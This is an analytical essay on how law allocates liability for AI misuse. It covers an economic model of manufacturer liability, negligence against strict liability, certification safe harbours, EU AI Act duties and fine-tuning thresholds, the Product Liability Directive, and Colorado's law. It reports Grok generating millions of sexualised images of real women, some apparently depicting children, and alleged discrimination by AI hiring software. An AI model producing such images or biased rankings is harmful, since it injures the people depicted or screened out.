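Besides making the phone call, developers can train a model to refuse, filter its answers or check who is using it. They will spend more on these precautions if they have to pay for misuse. The economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analysed this problem in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005).

In Hay and Spier's model, a consumer uses a product and may injure a bystander. The risk depends on both the product's design and the consumer's care. If consumers understand the risk and can afford to pay for the harm, Hay and Spier conclude that only the consumer should be liable. Consumers will then be careful, and they will pay extra for a safer product because it reduces the damages they expect to pay. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to make the product safer even without being liable. Making the manufacturer liable as well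 would weaken the consumer's reason to be careful.

This fails when consumers are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court would award. In that case, Hay and Spier favour making the manufacturer pay whatever the consumer can't, at least where consumers are similar.

Suppose misuse of a model causes a $1,000,000 loss once for every 10,000 users, so the expected harm is $100 per user. A user with $50,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so the user's expected cost is only $5. The developer could add a filter that costs $10 per user and prevents half of the harm, or $50 per user. The filter would benefit society overall, but it would save the user only $2.50, so the user won't pay $10 for it. The developer will add it voluntarily only if it bears more than a fifth of the loss, because a fifth of $50 is $10.

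The developer's choice then depends on the liability rule. The figures below are per user, and assume that courts make no mistakes and would consider it negligent to leave out the filter.

| Who is liable | Developer's cost without the filter | Developer's cost with the filter | Harm nobody pays for, if the developer takes the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user alone | $0 | $10 | $95 |
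| The user, with the developer paying whatever the user can't | $95 | $57.50 | $0 |
| The user, with the developer paying only for what its negligence caused and the user can't pay | $47.50 | $10 | $47.50 |

Both rules that make the developer liable lead it to add the filter, but they differ in who bears the harm that the filter doesn't prevent. If the developer must pay whatever the user can't, victims are fully compensated. Under negligence, a developer that added the filter isn't liable, so victims bear any losses the user can't pay for.

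Making the developer pay for all the harm can drive away harmless users. Most users will never hurt anyone, but a developer that can't tell which ones will must recover the $57.50 from each of them. A harmless user to whom the service is worth only $40 more than its other costs will then give it up. Hay and Spier conclude that holding only consumers liable may do less damage when users differ in this way.

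Their model also fits careless users better than malicious ones. Someone planning a crime will not pay extra for a filter, and may prefer a model without one. The threat of damages does not deter an attacker who intends to die. Market demand therefore can't be expected to produce safeguards against people like Van Rootselaar, so the developer needs another reason to provide them.

### Negligence or strict liability

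Under strict liability, a developer would pay for misuse however careful it had been. Ramakrishnan objects that this would make developers bear all the costs of their models while capturing only part of the benefits. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. In another, a model sends emails so efficiently that a criminal can spread malicious software to far more people. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay merely because it released a model with these useful abilities.

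The filter example can be extended to show his point. Suppose a feature earns the developer $30 per user and gives other people $70 of benefits that the developer can't charge for, perhaps because users share the software they write with it. With the filter, the feature is worth having because it provides $100 of benefits and costs society $60 ($10 for the filter and $50 of remaining harm). A developer that must pay $57.50 to earn $30 will remove the feature. Under negligence, the developer pays $10 for the filter and keeps the feature.

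Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who has argued for strict liability, suggested in a 2024 article quoted by Ramakrishnan that governments should reward AI's wider benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes rather than relax liability. Under this approach, a $70 subsidy for offering the feature would make it profitable again. Ramakrishnan replies that the subsidy must be tied to that feature. If the government gave the developer $70 per user for building AI, the developer could take the money and still remove the feature. He doubts that any agency could work out the right payment for each of a model's many uses.

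The need for a lot of information is a good objection to relying on subsidies, but it applies to negligence too. A court has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken and decide whether it was worth the cost. Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this is a serious weakness where nobody yet knows how to make a system safe. A developer that takes every known precaution avoids liability for negligence, even if it should have waited or invented a better one. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to wait or to look for better precautions.

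Weil is particularly concerned about catastrophes, where a developer can be judgment-proof too. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay at most 5% of the loss, so on the figures above it would not add the filter. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, awarded on top of compensation, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. The company would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

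Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan finds this more plausible but still sees problems. American courts have generally declined to impose this kind of liability on sellers of dangerous goods such as guns, reasoning that the danger lies in the use rather than the sale. It is also hard to decide which abilities should count. If the ability to attack power stations is abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software should count too, since defenders also need it. Ramakrishnan thinks the only real difference is the size of the risk, which courts already consider in negligence cases.

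He calls the view that developers should never answer for misuse "indefensible", though he accepts that judges may need to dismiss weak claims early. Negligence seems the better default for ordinary misuse, because many useful abilities can also do some harm. The case for strict liability is stronger for a few abilities that could kill very large numbers of people. If a developer doesn't know of a good safeguard for one of these, that is itself a reason not to release the model.

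### Ball's safe harbour

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes replacing most of this litigation with certification. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its rules, and the commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

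Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. If a fraudster calls thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He thinks intelligence has even more possible uses, so almost any misuse could look foreseeable to a jury. He also worries that claimants will sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on a model from Anthropic. If a business used Manus to do harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if it had contributed little.

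The telephone analogy fits some claims better than others. A phone company doesn't take part in the conversation, but ChatGPT allegedly gave Van Rootselaar encouragement and advice. A phone company also doesn't normally have employees listen to a customer's calls, find them alarming enough to cut off the line, and then consider calling the police. The analogy is more persuasive for the programming tutor, whose developer has no particular reason to suspect the pupil.

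In the filter example, Ball's safe harbour puts the developer back in the first row of the table, where it saves $10 by leaving out the filter. The developer would then include the filter only if the certifier required it. Certifiers may well know more about filters than a jury does, and they can act before anyone is hurt. But they would compete for developers' business, which gives them a reason to be lenient, and the threat of losing their licences would have to outweigh that incentive. Ball's plan is more demanding than the RISE Act, which would give developers immunity mainly for publishing documents.

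The safe harbour also doesn't specify who would compensate victims. Ball points out that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches them, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but he doesn't propose one. Under the safe harbour, the families in Tumbler Ridge would recover nothing from OpenAI unless they proved gross negligence or worse.

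### Grok and the images of real people

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, often beneath the women's own posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Elon Musk's xAI had trained Grok and also owned X, so it was both developer and deployer.

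Musk responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This amounts to making only the user liable, but Hay and Spier's conditions for that rule were not met. Many of the users were anonymous, and some lived in other countries. A woman whose picture 40 strangers had altered would have to find and sue each of them, which few could afford. Because users had little reason to expect to pay damages, they had little reason to want a safer Grok.

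On 9 January X limited image requests on the network to paying subscribers. Their payment details made them easier to identify, but they could still make the pictures. Five days later X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. This speed suggests that a safeguard was available from the start and did not cost much.

Blocking an image also avoids most of the difficulties with reporting people to the police. The company doesn't have to predict what anyone will do, because the harm is in the picture its own model is about to make. If the filter blocks a legitimate request, the user loses little more than a picture. Ramakrishnan's worry about lost benefits has little force here, since few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph without her consent. Negligence and strict liability would therefore both give xAI a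 reason to block these requests.

However, negligence law offers only limited protection against purely emotional harm. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to cases where a model causes such harm by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. Grok fits this description well, because a person who made such pictures on request and posted them under the victim's name would be doing something seriously wrong, no matter who had asked for them.

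Ball's safe harbour could widen the gap. He wants certifiers to concentrate on physical injury and loss of property, but the immunity would cover all tort claims over misuse. A certified xAI might then be protected from lawsuits about images that its certifier had never examined. Limiting the immunity to the kinds of harm the certifier checks would solve this and fit Ball's view that the protection should match the risks. Even without that change, xAI might lose its protection for the later images. The images appeared publicly on its own network, and a company that watched this for two weeks before blocking them could have trouble showing that it was merely careless.

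## European Union law: duties by role, and who answers for a modified model

The European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, divides responsibility by role. A company may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has no reasonable safeguards against them. A business that uses somebody else's system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the images.

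The ban would not have covered everything Grok produced. It does not apply to a picture that merely puts a woman in a bikini, and the Act's rules for users apply only to professional use, so other laws must cover a private person who asks for an image. But the ban requires the company offering the system to act before anyone is hurt, whereas an American court would usually consider the matter afterwards.

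### Roles in the AI Act

Most duties under the Act fall on "providers". The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model or an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. Providers therefore include both model developers and the companies that build on their models. A system is the model plus the interface and whatever else makes it usable. "Deployers" are the businesses and public bodies that use such systems. The definition in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* excludes people who use a system for personal purposes.

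Suppose a software vendor uses a developer's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retailer uses the tool to decide whom to interview. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, along with certain uses in education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

| | Role in the Act | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. For the most powerful models, also test for and reduce large-scale risks. | Since August 2025 |
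| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the data, design the tool so that people can oversee it, assess it before sale and monitor it afterwards. | From 2 December 2027 |
| Retailer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the tool, keep records and inform applicants. | From 2 December 2027 |
| Applicant | None | None | |

Article 53 requires the developer to give the vendor enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet the vendor's own obligations. The required minimum includes the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, the form of its inputs and outputs, and some information about its training data. It doesn't include tests of whether the model ranks job applicants fairly, though a vendor could argue that it can't understand the model's limits without them.

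Article 26 sets out the retailer's duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight, and make sure any data it controls are relevant and representative. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If the retailer has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when used as instructed, the retailer must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. The retailer must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

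A public authority can enforce these duties, so they give the vendor a better reason to rely on the retailer than a usage policy clause would. The retailer may still ignore them, as the sandblasting companies in *Humble Sand* widely ignored their legal duty to protect their workers. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the vendor to monitor how its tool performs after sale.

### What applies now

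Of the duties in the table, only the model developer's apply today. Enforcement of those duties began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rules quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Some general duties also apply, such as telling people they are talking to an AI.

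The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant has to rely on existing discrimination, employment and data protection law.

The amendments also clarify an exemption for older systems. A vendor that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same type without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives a vendor a reason to launch its hiring tool in November 2027 and then not redesign it, even if a redesign would make it fairer. The vendor may not be able to keep the same design for long, because developers retire old models and it would eventually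 have to move to a new one.

### How information gets lost on the way to the employer

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through almost the same hiring tool. The vendor's software inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt and sends it through an API to a general-purpose AI system, which returns a ranked shortlist with a reason for each choice. The vendor becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, even though it hasn't altered that system.

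This is one of three ways to take over a provider's duties under Article 25. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists them:

1. putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifying such a system;
3. changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. Under the amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The word "known" has the same weakness here as in the American RISE Act.

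The original provider can also avoid the duty to hand over documents by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that does so anyway has all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. That may be fair if the original provider really does not want this business, but it is much less fair if it also advertises its product to recruiters.

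The same article also requires the vendor and anyone who supplies part of its tool to agree in writing on the information, access and help the vendor will get. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend duties to cooperate to model developers. The final text adds AI models to the supplies that need a written agreement, but the more detailed duty to hand over documents and disclose known failure modes still applies only to the original provider of a *system*.

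A written agreement is also hard to make with a company the vendor has never dealt with. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the vendor may buy access from a cloud company or the maker of a chat system, and have no contract with the developer of the underlying model. The vendor may not know who all its suppliers are. The suppliers may not know how their services are used either, since a search engine's provider cannot tell that the program sending a query is screening job applicants.

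Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along the chain of contracts. The vendor would ask the cloud company, which would ask the developer. Only a supplier with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would owe the vendor anything under this part of Article 25. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses unless they had marketed their product for such a use or knowingly accepted it.

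This is more practical than asking every vendor to negotiate with every supplier, but each link adds a company that can delay or omit information. The cloud company's right to the information would depend on its contract with the developer, because Article 25 barely covers dealings further up the chain. The proposal would also suit large suppliers. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, though the paper states that the views are the author's own.

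Trade secrets are another obstacle, because a developer may not want to reveal how its model performs or where its training data came from, and the Act protects confidential business information. Schnurr suggests that an independent body could check the most sensitive material and give the vendor an assurance. The vendor would know that someone had checked the model, but it might still not know which applicants were at risk.

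Information also has to travel up the chain. If the retailer notices that the tool rarely shortlists people who have taken a career break, the vendor can't correct its prompt until the retailer reports the problem. The developer needs to hear about it too, because it may be supplying 50 other recruitment companies.

### When the employer changes the tool

Schnurr also imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs and later uses it to decide on promotions. The retailer feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used in training or testing, and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's purpose. The retailer would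 then become the provider and have to assess the tool again.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the score needed for an interview. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. How such changes are classified depends largely on what the vendor foresaw in its original assessment. If the vendor assessed the tool only for hiring shop assistants, a retailer that uses it to hire accountants may take on the vendor's duties, perhaps without realising it. Vendors can therefore partly decide how much of the later work falls on their customers.

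An employer may become a provider without buying a hiring tool. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if somebody checks the results by hand. Schnurr is less certain about staff who use a general assistant only to summarise CVs or compare candidates' qualifications. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but a summary that leaves out a candidate's best job can do as much damage as a low score. Still, if every such employer had a software maker's duties, many would ignore them, and few could test the model properly.

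Changing one system can also cause problems in another that has not changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one company's software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and another company's software uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first company's update makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system was tested with the old estimates and may now work less well. Neither company has necessarily made a substantial modification, so perhaps nobody has to test the two systems together.

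### One third of the original training compute

The Act has no precise rule for a company that modifies a general-purpose *model*, so the European Commission supplied one in a July 2025 guideline. The company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes this threshold as only indicative, so the Commission could depart from it.

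If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that modifies it becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations, of its own. On chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A company that fine-tunes the model with 1% of the original compute would spend about $420,000 and stay far below the threshold.

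Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier can't know or estimate it, the guideline sets the threshold at a third of a fixed number instead. For the most powerful models that number is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, above which the Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk", or risk that could affect society as a whole. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and a modifier of such a model can cross it simply because it doesn't know the model's training compute.

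| Operations used in the modification | Share of the original training | Provider if it knows the original figure? | Provider if it can't know or estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ | 1% | No | No |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 17% | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

A company that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. For less powerful models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification and consist mostly of adding to the original documentation.

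The threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small businesses from rules written for the largest AI companies. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because changes far below the threshold can weaken a model's safeguards or make it much more capable. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, most of the improvement techniques in one study raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

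Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, also finds that neither the Act nor the guideline specifies who must ensure that a modification below the threshold complies with the Act. The original developer may not know about the change, and the modifier is not a provider, so perhaps no one will update the model's documentation.

Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The original developer did not make the change, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system just because it is hateful. If the modifier doesn't count as a provider either, nobody has to carry out the safety evaluations that the Act normally requires for a model this powerful.

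### Proposals for smaller modifications

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but add a check they call consequence scanning. Before releasing a modified model, a company would assess what could go wrong, how severe the harm could be and how likely it was. If the modification created a major risk, the company would become a provider however little compute it had used.

Under this test, a company that connects a model to its ordinary archive would usually not become a provider, but one that connects it to a nuclear regulator's files might. A system prompt would normally count as a minor change unless it told the model to produce hate speech, for example. Hacker and Holweg would leave many other dangers to liability law. If a factory's chatbot gives workers outdated instructions for a machine, the fault lies in the choice of documents, and the evaluations required of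 model providers would probably not find it.

The test follows risk more closely than a compute threshold does, but it is less predictable. The company doing the scan has a strong incentive to conclude that its modification poses no major risk, because any other conclusion brings a lot of work, so a regulator would need to check at least some of the scans.

Williams and colleagues consider three broad approaches, which governments could combine.

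| | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the companies that modify models | Regulators can act directly against a dangerous modification. | There are thousands of them, many are small, and some lack the information or access to find the risks. |
| Make the original developers reduce the risk | There are few of them, and many already restrict or monitor fine-tuning. | They can't foresee every change, and may respond by forbidding useful modifications or watching customers too closely. |
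| Issue guidance and rely on liability law | Governments don't have to write rules for unknown risks. | Companies can ignore guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove what went wrong. |

They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and binding duties for the original developers, who would have to consider likely modifications in their own risk assessments. Governments would watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate modifiers too. Any such duties would cover only companies that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to suspect an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register and then show that their versions were safe enough.

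Williams and colleagues compare modifying an AI model to altering a drug or an aircraft. A generic drug maker can generally rely on the original manufacturer's safety evidence if it shows that its copy is equivalent, but a new dose or a new way of taking the drug may need further studies. Aviation regulators must approve any major change to a certified aircraft. The company making the change has to show that the altered aircraft is still safe, but it doesn't have to repeat every test on the original design.

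A modifier of an AI model could likewise use the original developer's safety evidence and show that its version stayed within the limits that evidence covered. This would be a sensible way to share the work. But engineers usually have a good idea which parts of an aircraft a new door will affect, whereas fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. A modifier would therefore have to repeat more of the original tests than the aircraft comparison suggests, which it can do only if the developer shares them.

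### Models that the developer can't take back

A developer loses control of a model when it releases the weights, so its most useful duties come before release. It can test how dangerous the model becomes when someone removes its safeguards or improves its abilities, and withhold the weights if the danger is too great. After release, the company that modifies the model is often best placed to test the result, because it has the weights and knows what it changed.

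Under the AI Act, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and architecture, does not have to write the documentation that Article 53 otherwise requires for regulators and downstream companies. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, for which it matters most that a release cannot be undone.

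The rule on written agreements exempts open-source suppliers of tools and components, but not open-source suppliers of general-purpose models. A vendor that downloads an open-weight model for its hiring tool would apparently need an agreement with the model's developer, even if the developer does not know the vendor exists. Schnurr's proposal to limit the duty to direct contracts concerning the high-risk system would remove this problem, but the vendor would then have only the information the developer chose to publish.

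The new ban on sexual images handles open weights more carefully. The test is whether a system will produce the images "without requiring significant technical modification". A developer could break the ban by releasing an image generator with no safeguards, but probably would not if somebody later removed the safeguards through substantial retraining. If people get around the safeguards, the developer must take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the system. For an open-weight model, that might mean publishing a safer version, though users would not have to install it.

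### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a government could reduce safety by regulating only the companies that put models to a particular use and not the models' developers.

Laufer and colleagues mathematically model the interaction between a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it. The developer and the specialist first bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how much to invest in the AI model's safety and performance, and the specialist improves on the result. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both, with penalties strict enough to make them comply. The researchers find that a weak minimum for the specialist alone can leave the final product less safe than it would be with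 no rule.

A simplified example, which leaves out performance and fixes the revenue split, shows why. Suppose each point of safety makes the product worth $12,000 more to customers, and the two companies share this equally. One point costs a company $1,000, two cost $4,000 and three cost $9,000, with the cost rising as the square of the number of points. Without regulation, each company provides three points, because a fourth would cost it another $7,000 and earn it only $6,000.

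| Rule | Developer provides | Specialist provides | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 6 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Specialist's product must reach 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Developer must provide 4, and the product must reach 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | $32,000 | $32,000 |

When the specialist has to reach five points whatever happens, the developer can stop spending on safety and leave all the safety work to the specialist, and the product drops from six points to five. The last row illustrates the paper's other main result, that suitable standards for both companies can make both better off. Each would gain if they both did more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule.

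The result depends on the rule being weak. In this example, a minimum of seven points for the specialist would raise safety, while a minimum of four would change nothing. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum, which is optimistic when companies disagree about how to test a hiring tool for bias. A real developer might also keep its safeguards to protect its reputation with other customers.

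The AI Act regulates both levels, so it is not the kind of law that Laufer and colleagues warn about. But it mainly requires documentation from developers whose models are not classed as posing systemic risk, and it places the detailed safety requirements for a hiring tool on the vendor. A model developer could comply fully and still leave the vendor to do most of the work on bias.

### The Product Liability Directive

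The EU has also rewritten its rules on compensating injured people. Its new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline may have to use the older national rules in the meantime.

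The Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI and software that people use over the internet. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The Directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose documents. It can also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

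The revised Product Liability Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool therefore cannot claim under it for the rejection. She would sue under discrimination law, where, according to Hacker and Holweg, any party that contributed significantly to the discrimination can be liable for all of it, even without being at fault.

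The pharmacy customer who took too much acetaminophen has a physical injury, so her claim fits the Directive better. The pharmacy chain would be the chatbot's manufacturer if it had the chatbot built and offered it under its own name. The model's developer would be a component manufacturer. Both can be liable if the model was defective and made the chatbot defective, and the customer can recover the full amount from either. The two companies can then argue over who should bear the cost.

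She would still face an argument about whether wrong advice is a defective product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new Directive also excludes mere information. A chatbot that generates its own advice differs from a printed column because a fault in the software produces the error, but courts have yet to decide whether that is enough to make the chatbot a defective product.

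A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The developer could therefore blame the pharmacy's system prompt. But the developer has no separate defence that it warned the pharmacy and reasonably relied on it, and the developer's contracts can't take away the customer's rights. The American component parts doctrine also generally protects the supplier of a sound part, so the two systems may often reach the same result when the model works properly.

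Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer too. The new manufacturer is not liable for defects in parts its change did not affect. The original manufacturer remains responsible for updates it controls, so a developer that releases a worse version of its model can't defend itself by showing that the first version was safe.

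Hacker and Holweg want "substantial modification" to mean the same thing in the Directive as in the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. If courts also applied the one-third compute threshold, hardly anyone who fine-tuned a model would become a manufacturer by modifying it, even if the fine-tuning caused the injury. Hacker and Holweg's own test would avoid that because it also considers risk. The pharmacy could in any case be liable as the manufacturer of the finished chatbot.

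One proposal for deciding who caused the harm is to test the original and modified models side by side. Suppose an expert asks each model the customer's question 1,000 times. If the original recommends a dangerous dose once and the pharmacy's fine-tuned version does so 60 times, the fine-tuning very probably caused the harm. If the figures are 55 and 60, the problem was already in the original model. If they are 20 and 60, both companies contributed and both may be liable. The test requires a copy of the original model, which a developer that regularly replaces its models may not keep unless the law obliges it to.

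The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a small model is not liable under it. If the pharmacy builds that model into its chatbot, the pharmacy is liable for the model's defects, so it has good reason to test the model first.

The exemption is less clear for a large company that gives its weights away, because it may still hope to sell cloud computing to the people who use them. A court could well call that a commercial activity, and the company would then be liable as a component maker for a model it can no longer correct.

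Claims that fall outside the Directive depend on national law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in 2025. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act's duties as a guide to what a careful company would do, and in countries such as Germany they think a breach of the Act could itself support a claim for damages. They also cite a 2013 German judgment that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew of defamatory suggestions in its search box, even though software had generated them automatically. A developer that learns from a vendor that its model marks down applicants with career breaks could have a similar duty to act.

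## Colorado's law and a mock-jury experiment: how damages are split

American courts already have a case about software that may mark down applicants with career breaks. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday (*Mobley v. Workday*) rather than the employers that had rejected him. Workday's software screens job applications for other companies. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

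Suing the vendor is more practical than suing each employer. An applicant whom 80 companies turned down would need 80 claims, each about a single decision, and might never learn which companies had used the software. But employment discrimination law mostly regulates employers, and Workday was not Mobley's employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that he sued it as the employers' agent.

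Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on that basis in July 2024. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

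In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action that could include millions of people. Labor and Employment Law Insights cites Workday's own figure of about 1.1 billion applications rejected through its system in the period. In June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software treats signs such as gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. Workday denies the claims. It told reporters that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

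In *Mobley*, Judge Lin has so far only let the claims against Workday continue, although *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes it as a case in which a court held a company liable. If the plaintiffs win, Workday will probably argue that much of the fault lies with the employers who chose its software, configured it and followed its rankings.

### Colorado's fault rule

Colorado has passed a law on how to divide that fault, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. It replaces a 2024 AI Act that never took effect and would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the new law as narrower and reliant on disclosure and consumer rights.

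The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about a person's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. A score or ranking counts if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Workday's argument that its tools do not make the hiring decision would therefore not exempt it.

The law calls the company that sells a hiring tool (here, the vendor) its "developer", even if the tool runs on someone else's model, and calls the employer the "deployer". The company that trained the underlying model also counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the model for such tools, but not if it had no actual knowledge that the vendor was building the model into one. This exception gives model companies a reason not to ask what their customers are making.

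- **The vendor** must tell employers what the tool is for, its known limitations and harmful uses, and the kinds of data that trained it. It must also explain how to monitor the tool and review its output, and give notice of significant updates.
- **The employer** must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of a rejection it must explain the tool's part in the decision and how to find out more, including the name of the tool and its developer. Applicants can ask to correct wrong data. They can also ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overrule the result, where this is commercially reasonable.

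Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement.

The law doesn't require either the vendor or the employer to test the tool for bias, so the duty to disclose "known" limitations has the same weakness as in the RISE Act. The disclosures could still help applicants sue. There has been little litigation over hiring software, and Claims Journal cites experts who think one reason is that many applicants don't know when employers use it.

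Section 6-1-1707 governs fault when somebody sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws over a decision that a covered tool materially influenced. Both the vendor and the employer may be liable, and the court must decide each one's share of the fault. The vendor is liable under this section only to the extent that the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. Complying with the disclosure duties is not a defence.

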